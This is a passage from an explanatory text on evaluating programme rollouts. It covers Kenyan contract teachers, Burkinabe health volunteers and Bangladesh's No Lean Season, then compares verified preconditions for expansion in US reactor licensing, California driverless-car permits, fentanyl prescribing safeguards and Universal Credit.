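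The researchers chose 192 schools across all eight provinces and sorted them into groups of three similar schools. Within each group, they randomly assigned one school to receive no extra teacher, one a contract teacher through the government, and one a contract teacher through World Vision Kenya, the local affiliate of an international charity. The programme ran for 17 months from June 2010, with the same rules under both providers. Most contract teachers were offered $67 a month and the rest $121, while civil service teachers averaged $261.

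After adjusting for the schools' earlier test scores, Bold and colleagues found that the charity's teachers raised pupils' scores by 0.18 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. The government's teachers raised them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The gap depends on that adjustment. Without it, the effects are 0.15 and 0.12. Schools in the government group happened to start with higher scores, so their similar final scores represented less progress. Bold and colleagues checked the random assignment and found no fault in it, which makes the adjustment reasonable. However, the adjusted gap of 0.16 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A second method, which compares each school with its own earlier results, gives a gap of 0.20, which is significant.

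Differences in hiring explain little. The government filled 88 percent of its posts at some point and the charity 86 percent, though the charity kept them filled longer, for an average of 13.0 months compared with 11.6. Nearly all the teachers taught the intended grade for at least part of the programme. Two-thirds of the government's teachers were friends or relatives of existing teachers or school committee members, compared with 37 percent of the charity's, but schools that hired friends or relatives did not improve less.

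Late pay may have mattered more. Salaries arrived three months late on average under the government and two months late under the charity, and pupils' scores improved less in schools with longer delays. Taken at face value, one extra month of delay accounts for about a third of the gap.

The plan also provoked political opposition. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union sued and organised a strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give all 18,000 permanent jobs. The agreement did not cover teachers in the trial, but 38 percent of those hired through the government said the union represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of those hired through the charity. In the government group, but not the charity group, pupils gained less if their contract teacher had contact with the union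 or worked alongside one of the 18,000. Bold and colleagues estimate that this exposure accounts for roughly half of the gap, but the estimate relies on about 100 teachers whose exposure was not randomly assigned.

The charity's results suggest that contract teachers can raise scores in Kenyan schools, so the idea was not simply wrong. If Bold and colleagues are right about the union, the government's version lacked a precondition that the plan took for granted, that teachers believed their jobs depended on their work. A survey asking teachers what they expected to happen when their contracts ended might have revealed this. Reading the contracts would not have, because both providers used the same terms. Expansion itself could also destroy this precondition, since 18,000 contract teachers threaten a union in a way that a few dozen do not.

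The ministry did not wait for the trial's results, which Bold and colleagues attribute to political pressure from outside the ministry. The trial also varied the teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether parents and others on school committees learned to oversee them. In government schools, the most successful combination was higher pay, central hiring and committee training, which raised scores by 0.53. The national programme dropped the committee training. The trial version most like the national programme lowered scores by 0.25, although that result could easily be due to chance. Each figure comes from only about four schools, so neither is conclusive, but together they would have given the ministry a reason to test the training further before dropping it.

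### Child health care in Burkina Faso

In 2009, Burkina Faso's health ministry began a programme called the Rapid Scale-Up in nine districts with high child mortality. Its main new element was having village volunteers treat children for malaria and diarrhoea, and in two districts also for pneumonia. It aimed to reduce deaths among children under five by 25 percent, from 110 to 82.5 per 1,000 live births.

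The plan depended on three things an evaluator could check. The ministry would train every volunteer in the nine districts, it would give each one a drug kit, and nurses would supervise the volunteers every two months, or monthly where volunteers treated pneumonia. Munos, Guiella and colleagues (2016) examined all three in *Independent Evaluation of the Rapid Scale-Up Program to Reduce Under-Five Mortality* and compared the programme districts with seven similar ones.

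The ministry had trained 3,399 volunteers in 2010 and 4,012 by 2013, and 99 percent of those treating children said they had received their first drug kit. But the ministry trained volunteers with written materials, and many of them could not read. Only 52 percent had practised on patients during training, and some training groups had as many as 150 people.

By 2013, 64 percent of the trained volunteers had treated any children in the past year. Of those who had, 38 percent had received a supervision visit in the past three months and 9 percent had every essential drug in stock. So about 6 percent of all trained volunteers were both treating children and fully stocked. The programme did not routinely monitor shortages, and nobody identified them as a problem until the evaluators' survey that year.

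More drugs alone would not have solved the problem. When the evaluators gave volunteers a full drug kit and watched them treat sick children, the volunteers treated only 36 percent of children with uncomplicated illnesses correctly. At the end of the programme, parents took only 7 percent of children with a fever to a volunteer. If the volunteers treated 36 percent of those children correctly, fewer than 3 in 100 children with a fever received the right care from them.

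The evaluators estimated that child mortality fell by 6.2 percent in the programme districts and 4.2 percent in the comparison districts. They calculated these figures from changes in how many people received each treatment, rather than by counting deaths directly. Most of the estimated fall in both areas came from bed nets, which a separate national campaign had largely supplied. Some of the programme's other targets were little use as a test because the planners had based them on data from 2003 and 2006, and the districts had already met four of them by the first survey in 2010.

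Munos and colleagues concluded that the programme had not reduced mortality, but could not say whether treatment by village volunteers works as a strategy. Hazel and Bryce (2016) discuss this evaluation and similar ones in Ethiopia and Malawi in their commentary *On Bathwater, Babies, and Designing Programs for Impact*. They warn against discarding what is essential along with what is not.

That verdict is right about the treatments, but the plan itself also had problems. The volunteers sold the drugs at a markup to earn a little money, and the evaluators thought that charging for drugs probably kept families away. The ministry also chose to rely on existing volunteers, who often could not read. Better supervision and full drug kits would not have changed either decision. An evaluator should therefore report implementation failures in training, supervision and supplies, and say separately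 that parts of the design may have been wrong.

### No Lean Season in Bangladesh

Farm labourers in rural Bangladesh have little work for about three months each year, known as the lean season. In an experiment between 2008 and 2011, researchers offered poor households small grants or loans to help a member travel elsewhere for work. Households that received the money were substantially more likely to send someone, and they ate more, according to *Exited Programs* by Evidence Action, a charity that expands programmes with good trial results. A second study in 2014 also had positive results. Evidence Action then turned the idea into No Lean Season, which lent labourers about $20 on condition that they migrated.

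No Lean Season's expansion had a written condition. The Global Innovation Fund, one of its funders, wanted at least 30,000 travel subsidies paid by the end of 2017, followed by growth towards 90,000 if a large randomised trial had positive results. The programme grew from 82 villages in 2016 to 699 in 2017, according to NCF. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, reports that the programme offered loans to 158,155 households in 2017. Households could decline the offer, so this figure does not show that the programme passed 90,000 subsidies before the trial results arrived.

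The 2017 trial found no evidence that the programme changed migration, and no statistically significant effect on income or consumption. GiveWell removed the programme from its list of top charities. Evidence Action stopped raising money for it while trying to find out what had gone wrong (WJCT, 2019), and closed it in June 2019. Evidence Action's *the greatest hits of 2019* attributes the closure to the disappointing results and the end of its relationship with the local partner that delivered the programme. That relationship ended after allegations that an investigation could not corroborate, according to Apolitical's *scaling what to do when the evidence disappoints*.

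The loan was supposed to lead people to migrate, earn more and then eat more. The trial found no sign that it increased migration, so the results for income and food do not show whether migration helps people who would otherwise have stayed at home. They also cannot show why the loans didn't increase migration. The offers may have reached the wrong households or come too late, which would be an implementation failure. But if staff made every offer as planned and people still did not leave, the idea that a small loan is enough to persuade them failed at that scale.

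GiveWell notes that both the delivery and the evaluation in 2017 differed from earlier rounds, which makes an implementation failure plausible but does not establish one. Better monitoring might have settled the question, but the local partner was monitoring a programme whose field staff it had hired and managed, as GiveWell's *Evidence Action's No Lean Season* explains. The verdict on the cause should be "not shown". Evidence Action said it was not claiming that migration subsidies don't work, only that rebuilding the programme would cost too much compared with its other opportunities.

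The trial worked as a checkpoint by giving Evidence Action a reason to stop before growing further. It could not prevent the jump to 699 villages, because researchers needed a large programme to test.

### Adjusting for partial delivery

Because low reach dilutes a programme's average effect, as explained earlier, an evaluator can work backwards from that average to the effect on the people served:

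effect among people served = effect among all intended recipients / share served

Suppose a teaching programme raises scores by 0.05 standard deviations on average across all the pupils it was meant for. If it served 30 percent of them, the effect among those served was 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. If it served 90 percent, the effect was about 0.06. In the first case, an education ministry should look at why so few pupils took part, while in the second it should doubt that the teaching does much.

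The calculation is simple, but it needs several assumptions:

- The programme and comparison groups would have had the same results without the programme. Random assignment makes this likely.
- The programme has no effect on people it does not serve. If each unserved pupil gained 0.02 because classes became quieter, the effect on those served would be about 0.12 rather than 0.17.
- Nobody in the comparison group receives the programme. If 10 percent do, the evaluator should divide by the difference between the two shares, which is 0.20, and the answer becomes 0.25. It then applies to people who took part only because their group was offered the programme, and it also requires that the offer put nobody off.
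- "Served" means the same thing for everyone. If some pupils attended every lesson and others attended one, a single share hides the difference.

The result describes the people served, who may be unusually keen or needy. It predicts the effect of serving everyone only if the rest would respond the same way.

Dividing the average effect by the share of people served also magnifies uncertainty. Suppose a trial finds an average effect of zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.04. If the programme served 90 percent of people, the interval for those served is still about −0.04 to 0.04, so a large benefit is unlikely. If it served 8 percent, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and the trial provides almost no evidence about whether the idea works. The adjustment can therefore show that a trial was too weak a test to count as a failure, though it cannot turn a failure into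 a success.

In Kenya, empty posts cannot explain why the government's teachers achieved so little. The charity kept its posts filled for 76 percent of the 17 months, and the government for 68 percent. Dividing each effect by the matching share raises the charity's from 0.18 to about 0.24 and the government's from 0.02 to about 0.03.

### Why comparing good sites with bad ones can mislead

A simpler approach would be to compare sites that delivered the programme well with sites that delivered it badly. If patients did better at the good sites, the idea would seem to work, and bad delivery could explain the poor overall result.

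But sites that implement a programme well usually differ from the rest in other ways too. Suppose the ministry's drug does nothing, and 80 percent of patients recover in well-run clinics and 70 percent in badly run ones, with or without it. The well-run clinics also follow the dosing schedule more closely because they are better managed. Comparing clinics that follow the schedule closely with those that don't would make a useless drug appear to raise the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

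The error can also go the other way. If the most committed nurses work in the poorest districts, the districts with high fidelity will have sicker patients, and a good drug may look useless or even harmful.

The Kenyan data show how hard such comparisons are to interpret. Bold and colleagues randomly varied how many months each group of pupils was supposed to have a contract teacher. Based on those assigned months, a full 17 months with a teacher from the charity raised scores by 0.17. Among schools that actually employed a teacher and kept to the plan, the estimate was 0.30. Some of that increase is expected, because pupils learn nothing from an empty post. But schools that can keep a teacher and follow a plan may also be improving for other reasons, and nobody can separate the two effects using these figures.

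It is safer to keep the original randomly assigned groups and adjust the overall result for delivery. Better still, researchers can give randomly chosen sites extra help with delivery and see whether their results improve.

### Targeted teaching

Angrist and Meager's *Implementation Matters* applies the partial-delivery adjustment to a body of research on targeted instruction, in which teachers group pupils by what they already know instead of by age or grade. The main analysis covers eight programmes in India and Kenya with nearly 75,000 pupils. All eight were tested in randomised trials, but the share of pupils who took part ranged from 8 to 90 percent.

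Volunteers ran five of the programmes. Their effects on all intended pupils differed about tenfold, but most of the difference disappeared after the adjustment:

| Volunteer-led programme | Effect among all intended pupils | Effect among pupils served |
|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra, 2001 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Uttar Pradesh, 2005 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Bihar, 2008 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Uttar Pradesh, 2012 (20-day camps) | 0.33 | 0.76 |
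| Uttar Pradesh, 2012 (10-day camps) | 0.43 | 0.78 |

The effect of 0.04 in the 2005 Uttar Pradesh trial is weak evidence against the idea, because only 8 percent of the pupils attended. Adjusted for attendance, the estimate is 0.47, but its interval runs from −0.26 to 1.20, so the trial alone could not show whether the teaching worked.

Angrist and Meager attributed 96 percent of the variation between the volunteer-led programmes to real differences in their effects before the adjustment, and none of it afterwards. The second figure probably exaggerates the agreement, because division widens the intervals and makes real differences harder to detect. Still, four of the five adjusted effects lie between 0.74 and 0.78, which would be very unlikely if delivery did not matter.

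Delivery was only part of the explanation. In the three programmes run by schoolteachers, the adjustment raised the average effect from 0.07 to 0.21, still far below the volunteers' 0.76. The teachers and volunteers mostly ran different programmes in different places, so the gap may not be entirely due to who taught. But a government that plans to use its own teachers should not expect the volunteers' results, even if every pupil attends.

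Angrist and Meager also explain why a disappointing result cannot be interpreted without data on delivery. They extend the link between reach and average effect to delivery of any kind:

observed effect = *m* × *θ*

where *m* is the degree of delivery, from 0 to 1, and *θ* is the effect the programme would have if fully delivered. An observed effect of 0.05 could come from a strong programme that was barely delivered (*m* = 0.1 and *θ* = 0.5) or a weak one that was fully delivered (*m* = 1 and *θ* = 0.05). An observed effect of zero is worse, since if *m* is zero then *θ* could be anything. Yet when they reviewed randomised education trials published between 2019 and 2022, only 12 percent reported either a measure of delivery or an effect adjusted for it.

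The formula assumes that half the delivery produces half the effect. This is reasonable if *m* is the share of pupils who attend, but less so if *m* is the share of a programme's parts that staff deliver, because some parts are useless without others. For example, a clinic with a trained nurse but no drug does not produce half the benefit. In Kenya, higher pay seemed to help mainly when the school committee had also received training, although few schools had both.

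To test whether better delivery causes better results, Angrist and Meager ran a new trial in Botswana with 52 classes and more than 1,000 pupils. They randomly assigned some classes to receive more detailed assessments and more precise grouping than the programme normally provided. This raised the programme's effect by up to 0.22 standard deviations. Because the assignment was random, the improvement cannot simply reflect better schools. Angrist co-founded Youth Impact, the organisation that runs the programme, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

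### Can bad delivery excuse any failure?

Rossi (1978), looking back on a decade of evaluations, concluded that the expected value of any measured effect of a social programme is zero. Effects also tend to shrink between trials and large programmes. Supporters of a disappointing programme can almost always find a fault in its delivery, because no large programme runs perfectly. If they blame delivery every time, no result can count against their idea.

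Missing preconditions are much harder to abuse as an excuse if planners name the preconditions beforehand. In Burkina Faso, the plan called for supervision every two months and a drug kit for every volunteer, so the evaluators did not have to invent a standard after seeing the results. If a programme meets all its stated preconditions and still disappoints when staff deliver it as planned, its supporters should accept that the idea was wrong. They may propose a new precondition, but that makes it a new idea, which needs its own test.

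If nobody wrote the preconditions down, an evaluator can check whether successful sites had the same fault as the failed ones. In Kenya, schools were supposed to split classes so that each teacher had fewer pupils. Average class sizes barely fell in either the government's schools or the charity's, but pupils in the charity's schools still improved, so class size is unlikely to explain the government's failure.

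The fairest test of an idea is to find sites that already meet the preconditions and randomly choose which receive the programme. If the ministry has 60 clinics with trained nurses and a steady supply of the drug, it can start treatment in 30 chosen at random. If patients at those 30 then do no better than patients at the others, it would be hard to blame missing preconditions, provided the preconditions continued to hold and there were enough patients to detect a benefit.

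An idea can pass that test and still fail as a policy. Suppose a programme raises scores by 0.30 in districts that meet its preconditions and does nothing elsewhere. If only one district in ten can meet them, the average effect is 0.03. A simpler programme that raises scores by 0.08 everywhere would do more good for the same money. Angrist and Meager left out some trial groups in which targeted instruction had not taken place. That makes sense when estimating how well the teaching can work, but an official deciding whether to fund it also needs to know how often it fails to take place.

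By this standard, the Kenyan and Burkinabe programmes look weaker than a verdict of implementation failure suggests. About 90 percent of Kenyan primary pupils attended government schools, and World Vision worked in only a small fraction of districts, so Kenya could not simply hand the programme to World Vision. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that very few places have delivered treatment by community health workers at scale well enough to reduce deaths. A health ministry considering the same strategy should treat that record as evidence against a rapid expansion, though it does not show whether the treatment would work with better delivery.

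Such a verdict can change, because preconditions can become easier to meet. If the ministry's drug fails because most clinics cannot keep it cold, a version that survives at room temperature would justify another trial. If the ministry instead promises to manage the refrigerators better, it would need to show that it can keep them running before another trial is justified.

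## What happens when expansion must wait for verified conditions?

A new nuclear reactor in the United States cannot load fuel until the regulator finds that it meets every acceptance criterion in its licence. California requires driverless-car companies to get permits in phases. From 2012, US doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a safety programme before using certain fast-acting fentanyl medicines outside hospital. By contrast, the department that had to deliver Universal Credit, Britain's benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes, set its own timetable.

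| | Who sets the condition | Who verifies it | What counts as evidence | Who can change or waive it | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | The regulator, in the licence | The operator, then the regulator | Results of inspections, tests and analyses | The regulator, through a licence amendment or exemption | Inspectors found badly installed safety cables, and construction ran years late |
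| California's driverless cars | The state | The state, partly from company reports | Test miles, a safety case and incident data | The state, through its rules and permits | The state suspended one company's permits within three months of approving wider service |
| Fast-acting fentanyl | The medicines regulator | Prescribers, pharmacies and the manufacturers | At first, mainly enrolment and signed forms | The medicines regulator, by modifying the programme | Many patients appear not to have met the medical condition for safe use |
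| Universal Credit | The department | The department, with public auditors reporting later | The department lacked adequate measures of progress | The department | The department stopped work on national roll-out and wrote off £34 million of IT |

### Vogtle's acceptance criteria

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to license reactors in two steps, first with a construction permit and later with an operating licence. In 1989 it introduced a combined licence that covers both. Vogtle 3, in Georgia, was the first reactor cleared to start up under the new process, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 approved to load fuel*.

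A combined licence contains a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, known as ITAAC. Each entry specifies how the operator must check part of the plant and what result counts as success. By law, meeting all the criteria must be enough to give reasonable assurance that the operator has built the plant, and will run it, as the licence requires. The regulator therefore has to define "ready" when it issues the licence, years before anyone wants to load fuel.

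According to NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document, Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*, the operator, Southern Nuclear, sent NRC a notice after completing each entry, summarising what it had done and why the result met the criterion. NRC did not accept a bare statement that the work was complete. Its staff read every notice and checked that the wording matched the licence exactly, that the method was sound and repeatable, and that no relevant inspection finding remained open. If a notice lacked enough information, they rejected it and the operator had to submit a new one.

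NRC also sent inspectors, because reading a notice does not show that the work behind it was good. They targeted about 37 percent of Unit 3's entries, mainly those where inspection would provide the most assurance. Other inspectors worked at the site throughout construction and read the operator's internal problem records daily.

Unit 3's licence originally contained 875 entries, but 398 remained when the operator reported on 29 July 2022 that all were complete. Unit 4's list shrank from 869 to 364, according to NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document, Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4*. NRC attributes the reductions to licence amendments and exemptions, including some that merged entries or removed duplicates. The lower totals alone don't show that the operator dropped difficult conditions. Because the operator needed NRC's approval for these changes, an evaluator can look up what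 happened to a missing entry, which is much harder when a ministry quietly lowers its target.

During construction of Vogtle Unit 3, inspectors made 121 findings, of which 64 concerned a specific acceptance criterion. NRC rated all 64 green, the lowest of its four levels of significance. It rated two of the other 57 white, the next level up, and both involved electrical cables. Safety cables must be physically separate from other cables so that a single fault cannot disable both, but some were less than an inch apart inside their cabinets. The operator had also missed widespread faults in the structures that support cables during an earthquake. The operator traced the problems to project leaders who had not fully applied the quality requirements or properly supervised the work.

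Neither white finding was material to a specific acceptance criterion under the NRC's definitions. An evaluator who checked only the 398 listed items could therefore have missed the most serious problems that inspectors found. Even with a good list, somebody needs to walk around the site and look for faults that the list does not cover.

### Driverless cars in California

Under California's current rules, a company first tests its vehicles with a safety driver, then tests them without one, and only then applies to deploy them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty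 Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The company must also provide a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

A mileage requirement is easy to check, but it provides limited evidence about rare harm. Suppose a company's cars complete 50,000 driverless miles without injuring anyone. If the risk is the same on every mile, the rule of three gives an upper limit of

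3/50,000 = 60 injuries per million miles

For 500,000 miles, the limit is 6 per million. To rule out a rate above 1 per million with the same confidence, the company would need three million miles without an injury. The required miles are most useful for finding common faults, and the state has to rely on the safety case for rare ones. The company also needs to drive those miles on the kinds of roads and in the kinds of weather where the cars will later operate, because a car that drives well on a wide suburban road in sunshine may struggle in a crowded city at night.

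California approved an expansion of driverless taxi service in August 2023, then reversed part of it that October by suspending the permits of Cruise, one of the operators. The suspension alone does not show whether the preconditions were unmet in August, stopped being met later, or were too weak. To find out, an evaluator would need to know what the state required in August and what evidence it had then.

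The 2026 rules give the state more options. According to the California DMV, it can limit a company's fleet size, or the locations, speeds and weather in which its cars operate, when necessary for public safety. A regulator that can only approve or suspend may hesitate to shut down a whole service over a problem that occurs only in fog. With the power to set limits, it can keep the cars off the road in fog while the company fixes the problem.

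The rules also add sources of evidence. Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an apparent traffic violation have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). These notices are particularly valuable because they do not depend on the company to notice a problem and report it. The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour by a company's vehicles. Companies must report collisions, system failures and immobilised vehicles, along with the miles they travel, which are needed to judge whether a given number of collisions is high or low.

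Anyone who later evaluates a 2026 permit will need to check which rules applied on the day California granted it. Some provisions took effect immediately and others are being phased in, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

### Fast-acting fentanyl

Transmucosal immediate-release fentanyls are lozenges, tablets and sprays that deliver a powerful opioid through the lining of the mouth or nose. Doctors use them for breakthrough cancer pain, which comes on suddenly despite a patient's regular painkillers. They can stop a person's breathing at any dose if the person is not used to opioids. The main medical requirement for safe use is therefore opioid tolerance, meaning the patient has taken a substantial daily dose of another opioid, such as 60 milligrams of oral morphine, for at least a week.

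The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a safety programme for these medicines in December 2011, and it began in March 2012. Under the rules described in FDA (2018), prescribers and pharmacies had to complete training and enrol, and distributors could supply only enrolled pharmacies. A patient was enrolled when a pharmacy processed their first prescription. The prescriber then had ten working days to send in an agreement that both of them had signed, and the patient could receive up to three prescriptions before it arrived. Before the pharmacy dispensed a prescription, its computer contacted the programme to confirm that the requirements had been met.

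The computer could check whether people had enrolled and whether a form was on file, but not whether the patient was opioid tolerant, so the programme relied on the prescriber's signature. At first, the prescriber signed a statement that began "My patient is opioid tolerant." Some prescribers complained that the form restricted their judgement and could keep patients from getting the medicine. In November 2013, FDA approved a new version in which prescribers signed that they understood which patients count as tolerant. A prescriber could then sign truthfully for a patient who was not tolerant. FDA later wrote that it was unclear how the change had affected prescribing.

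Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, compared the programme's paperwork with what happened to patients. Through the Freedom of Information Act, they obtained 4,877 pages of documents, including the manufacturers' annual assessments and FDA's responses. Four years into the programme, the manufacturers searched prescription records for signs that patients had been taking another opioid before they received fentanyl. They found no evidence of opioid tolerance for 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51 percent. FDA's briefing gives the figure from that analysis as up to 42 percent. A year later, the manufacturers repeated the analysis for each product, and the share ranged from 34.6 to 55.4 percent.

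The programme's other measures looked much better. In the five-year survey, 88 percent of prescribers knew that patients without tolerance should not use the medicines. FDA and the manufacturers had agreed that 65 percent would be adequate for questions like this, but FDA had set no numerical target for the programme's intended outcome. The survey may also have overstated prescribers' knowledge, since only about 6 percent of those contacted across the five surveys responded before the surveys closed, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

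The manufacturers were responsible for finding prescribers who broke the rules, but they also profited from the prescriptions. Their plan allowed them to warn, suspend or remove anyone who prescribed to a patient without tolerance. In the first five years, they reported finding no such prescriptions through their monitoring and removed nobody, although their own analysis of prescription records suggested that there had been thousands.

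Prescription records could miss opioids that a patient received in hospital or paid for in cash, so they can't prove that the patient lacked tolerance. FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* gives some reason to think the problem was real. It examined 153,385 episodes of treatment with opioids that are only for tolerant patients, using health records as well as insurance claims, and found no evidence of prior tolerance in more than half. But it covered a wider group of drugs, and health records have gaps too. Tolerance should be judged "not shown" for many individual patients, but the evidence for the programme as a whole is strong enough to conclude that enrolment did not reliably ensure that patients were opioid-tolerant.

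Reports of harm would not have revealed that doctors were prescribing to patients without tolerance. In the sixth year, the manufacturers identified 568 cases of addiction, overdose, death or exposure in children. None of the reports described a patient without tolerance, but many lacked the details needed to tell. FDA warned against treating the absence of such reports as evidence that doctors were prescribing appropriately. It also did not know whether prescribing to patients without tolerance had led to worse outcomes.

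FDA was slow to act on what it learned. It first asked for the analysis of prescription records in August 2015, more than three years after the programme began, and concluded in December 2017 that the programme was not meeting its overall goal. *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program* (Brennan, 2019) reported FDA's March 2019 announcement that prescribers would have to document tolerance, the programme's central condition, with each outpatient prescription. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers*, FDA approved this direct check in December 2020, for introduction in March 2021, nine years after the programme's launch, and also required outpatient pharmacies to verify tolerance before dispensing.

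### Universal Credit

The Department for Work and Pensions planned to introduce Universal Credit for all new claims nationwide in October 2013, but missed that date because its systems were not ready. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, published a report on what had gone wrong, *Universal Credit: early progress* (2013).

The department chose an ambitious timetable and then took risks to meet it. It adopted a project management method it had never used on anything so large or complex. It could not explain to the auditors how it had originally decided on its plans or assessed whether they were feasible. It also lacked a detailed view of how Universal Credit would work, which made it difficult to say what a finished system should do. With no adequate measures of progress, managers could not tell how far behind they were.

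By the time of the audit, the department had spent £425 million, more than 70 percent of it on IT. It had written off £34 million of its IT systems and did not know whether the rest could support a national service. The existing system could not identify potentially fraudulent claims, so staff used several manual checks. These checks worked on a small scale, but the auditors judged that they would be neither feasible nor adequate nationally.

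In early 2013, the department stopped work on its plans for national roll-out and reconsidered its options. It decided to extend its pilots to six more sites, which would take only the simplest claims, instead of opening to all new claims that October. Slowing down was sensible, but good results from those sites would be little evidence of whether the system could handle a claimant whose earnings, housing and family circumstances all changed in the same month.

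### Paper compliance

Paper compliance means having the documents a precondition requires without meeting the condition itself. It can happen without anyone lying. A fentanyl prescriber could complete the training, understand the rules, sign an accurate form and still prescribe to the wrong patient.

The signed forms were weak evidence, like the training certificates in the manager's file. If 98 percent of tolerant patients and 96 percent of other patients have a form, finding one would raise an evaluator's confidence that a patient is tolerant from 50 percent to only about 50.5 percent. These form rates are invented, but a programme that requires a form for every patient will tend to produce similar ones.

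Enforcing the paperwork more strictly would not help, because if every patient had a form, having one would not be evidence of tolerance. The prescription records were more useful because pharmacies and insurers kept them for another purpose, just as the clerk keeps travel records to reimburse nurses.

Vogtle's operator also produced a great deal of paperwork, but NRC checked some of it against the plant. NRC read all the notices and inspected only a sample of the work, so World Nuclear News overstated the check when it reported that NRC had independently verified all 398 entries. If inspectors chose 37 percent of the entries at random and caught every fault in them, they would still miss a single wrong notice 63 percent of the time. With five wrong notices, they would miss all five only about 10 percent of the time. NRC did not choose at random but concentrated on entries that were more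 worth inspecting. Its sample was better suited to catching an operator whose checks were generally poor than to finding one isolated mistake.

### Deadlines set before anyone knows the capacity

When a department announces a launch date before it knows what its systems can do, each unmet precondition becomes a reason to delay the launch. Managers may respond by weakening the precondition or by using temporary labour to fill the gap, as the department did with manual fraud checks. Temporary fixes can be reasonable in a pilot, but they can also make it look ready for expansion when it works only because it is small.

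If the start is delayed but the end date stays the same, the later stages must move faster, and staff have less time to correct errors between them. Suppose a department plans to transfer 6 million people to a new benefit over four years, or 125,000 a month. If it starts two years late and keeps the same end date, it must transfer 250,000 a month. The National Audit Office warned of this danger when the Department for Work and Pensions was still considering a 2017 completion date for Universal Credit. Managers who delay one stage should therefore reconsider every later date.

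Under NRC's rules, an operator must list any unfinished entries 225 days before it plans to load fuel and explain how it will complete them. This gives NRC and the public early warning that a date may be unrealistic. The operator's promise to finish is not enough, because it must still submit a completion notice for each entry later.

### Conditions checked once and never again

Patients can lose their tolerance to opioids. If they stop taking their regular opioid, they must also stop taking the fast-acting fentanyl, because a dose they previously used safely could kill them. In surveys, pharmacists and patients were often unaware of this rule. A form signed at the start of treatment cannot show whether a patient is still tolerant six months later. FDA began requiring evidence of tolerance with each outpatient prescription, so prescribers and pharmacists had to keep checking a condition that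 prescribers had previously addressed at enrolment.

Reactor equipment can also change after it passes a test. If new information materially undermines a completed entry, the operator must notify NRC and show that the plant still meets the criterion. This happened for three entries at Unit 3 and four at Unit 4. Once NRC finds that the plant has met all the acceptance criteria, they stop being requirements, and the licence's operating rules, called technical specifications, take effect. After that finding, Unit 3's operator still had to finish construction work, maintenance and tests before it could load fuel, according to an NRC inspection report.

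When to check again depends on what could make the condition fail. For fentanyl, a patient's other prescriptions can change between pharmacy visits. For Universal Credit, the main threat was growth, because staff could check every claim by hand at a few sites but not across a national service. A department in that position should test its fraud checks again before each expansion, using the number of claims it expects in the next stage.

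### What waiting costs

Vogtle's two new reactors were years behind schedule and billions of dollars over budget when NRC cleared Unit 3 to load fuel, according to Industrial Info Resources. The dates do not support blaming NRC's final review of the hundreds of acceptance criteria for the delay. NRC documented the end of its review for Unit 3 five days after the operator reported that everything was complete. For Unit 4, it took eight days, according to another NRC inspection report. The criteria may still have added to the delay during construction, since the operator had to carry out the tests and document the results, but these sources do not show by how much. Some of that work would have been necessary in any properly built plant.

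The fentanyl programme's checks also delayed some patients' prescriptions. When the programme initially rejected a prescription, the average time to resolve the problem rose from 2.1 days in the two-year assessment to almost 7 days in the six-year one. The median rose from a few minutes to about 2 days, so a minority of very long waits pulled up the average. A week is a long wait for someone with severe cancer pain, particularly if the only problem is an incomplete form.

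The number of people receiving these medicines fell from about 24,000 in 2010 to 5,000 in 2017, and FDA did not know how much of the fall the programme caused. More careful prescribing, insurance rules and wider concern about opioids could all have contributed. Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate* reports that prescriptions in the Medicare drug programme, which mainly covers older people, fell in the safety programme's first year but were back near their earlier level by the end of 2014. That recovery makes it harder to attribute the long decline to enrolment alone. The manufacturers ended production in September 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still using the medicines, and FDA said it had not asked them to stop.

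A programme can therefore cause delays without providing much protection. The original fentanyl checks held up some prescriptions over paperwork but let through many for patients who may not have been opioid-tolerant. Replacing a form that provides little information with a quick search of the patient's prescriptions could make such a programme faster and safer.

Whether a check is worth the wait depends on how long it takes. Suppose that opening the ministry's new clinics a month earlier would save 20 lives, but there is a 30 percent chance that the nurses are not ready, in which case opening would cause 50 more deaths than it prevented. A check that always caught the problem would save 0.30 × 50 = 15 lives on average. If it delayed every clinic by a month, 20 lives would be lost and the check would do more harm than good. If it took a week, about 5 lives would be lost and the check would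 be well worth doing. This leaves out the time needed to retrain the nurses, but it shows why an official who wants a check should also try to make it quick.

One way to do that is to verify conditions as people complete them, rather than all at the end. The NRC was able to finish its final reviews at Vogtle in days because its staff had been reading notices and inspecting work for years. The ministry could likewise test each clinic's nurses as they finish training and let that clinic open once it meets all its conditions, instead of holding 450 clinics back until the slowest one is ready.

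## What does checking preconditions do for forecasts?

A forecast that an expansion will succeed combines three forecasts: that somebody attempts it, that its preconditions hold, and that it then works. Forecasters who give one number for all three will find it hard to judge how much to revise that number when news arrives.

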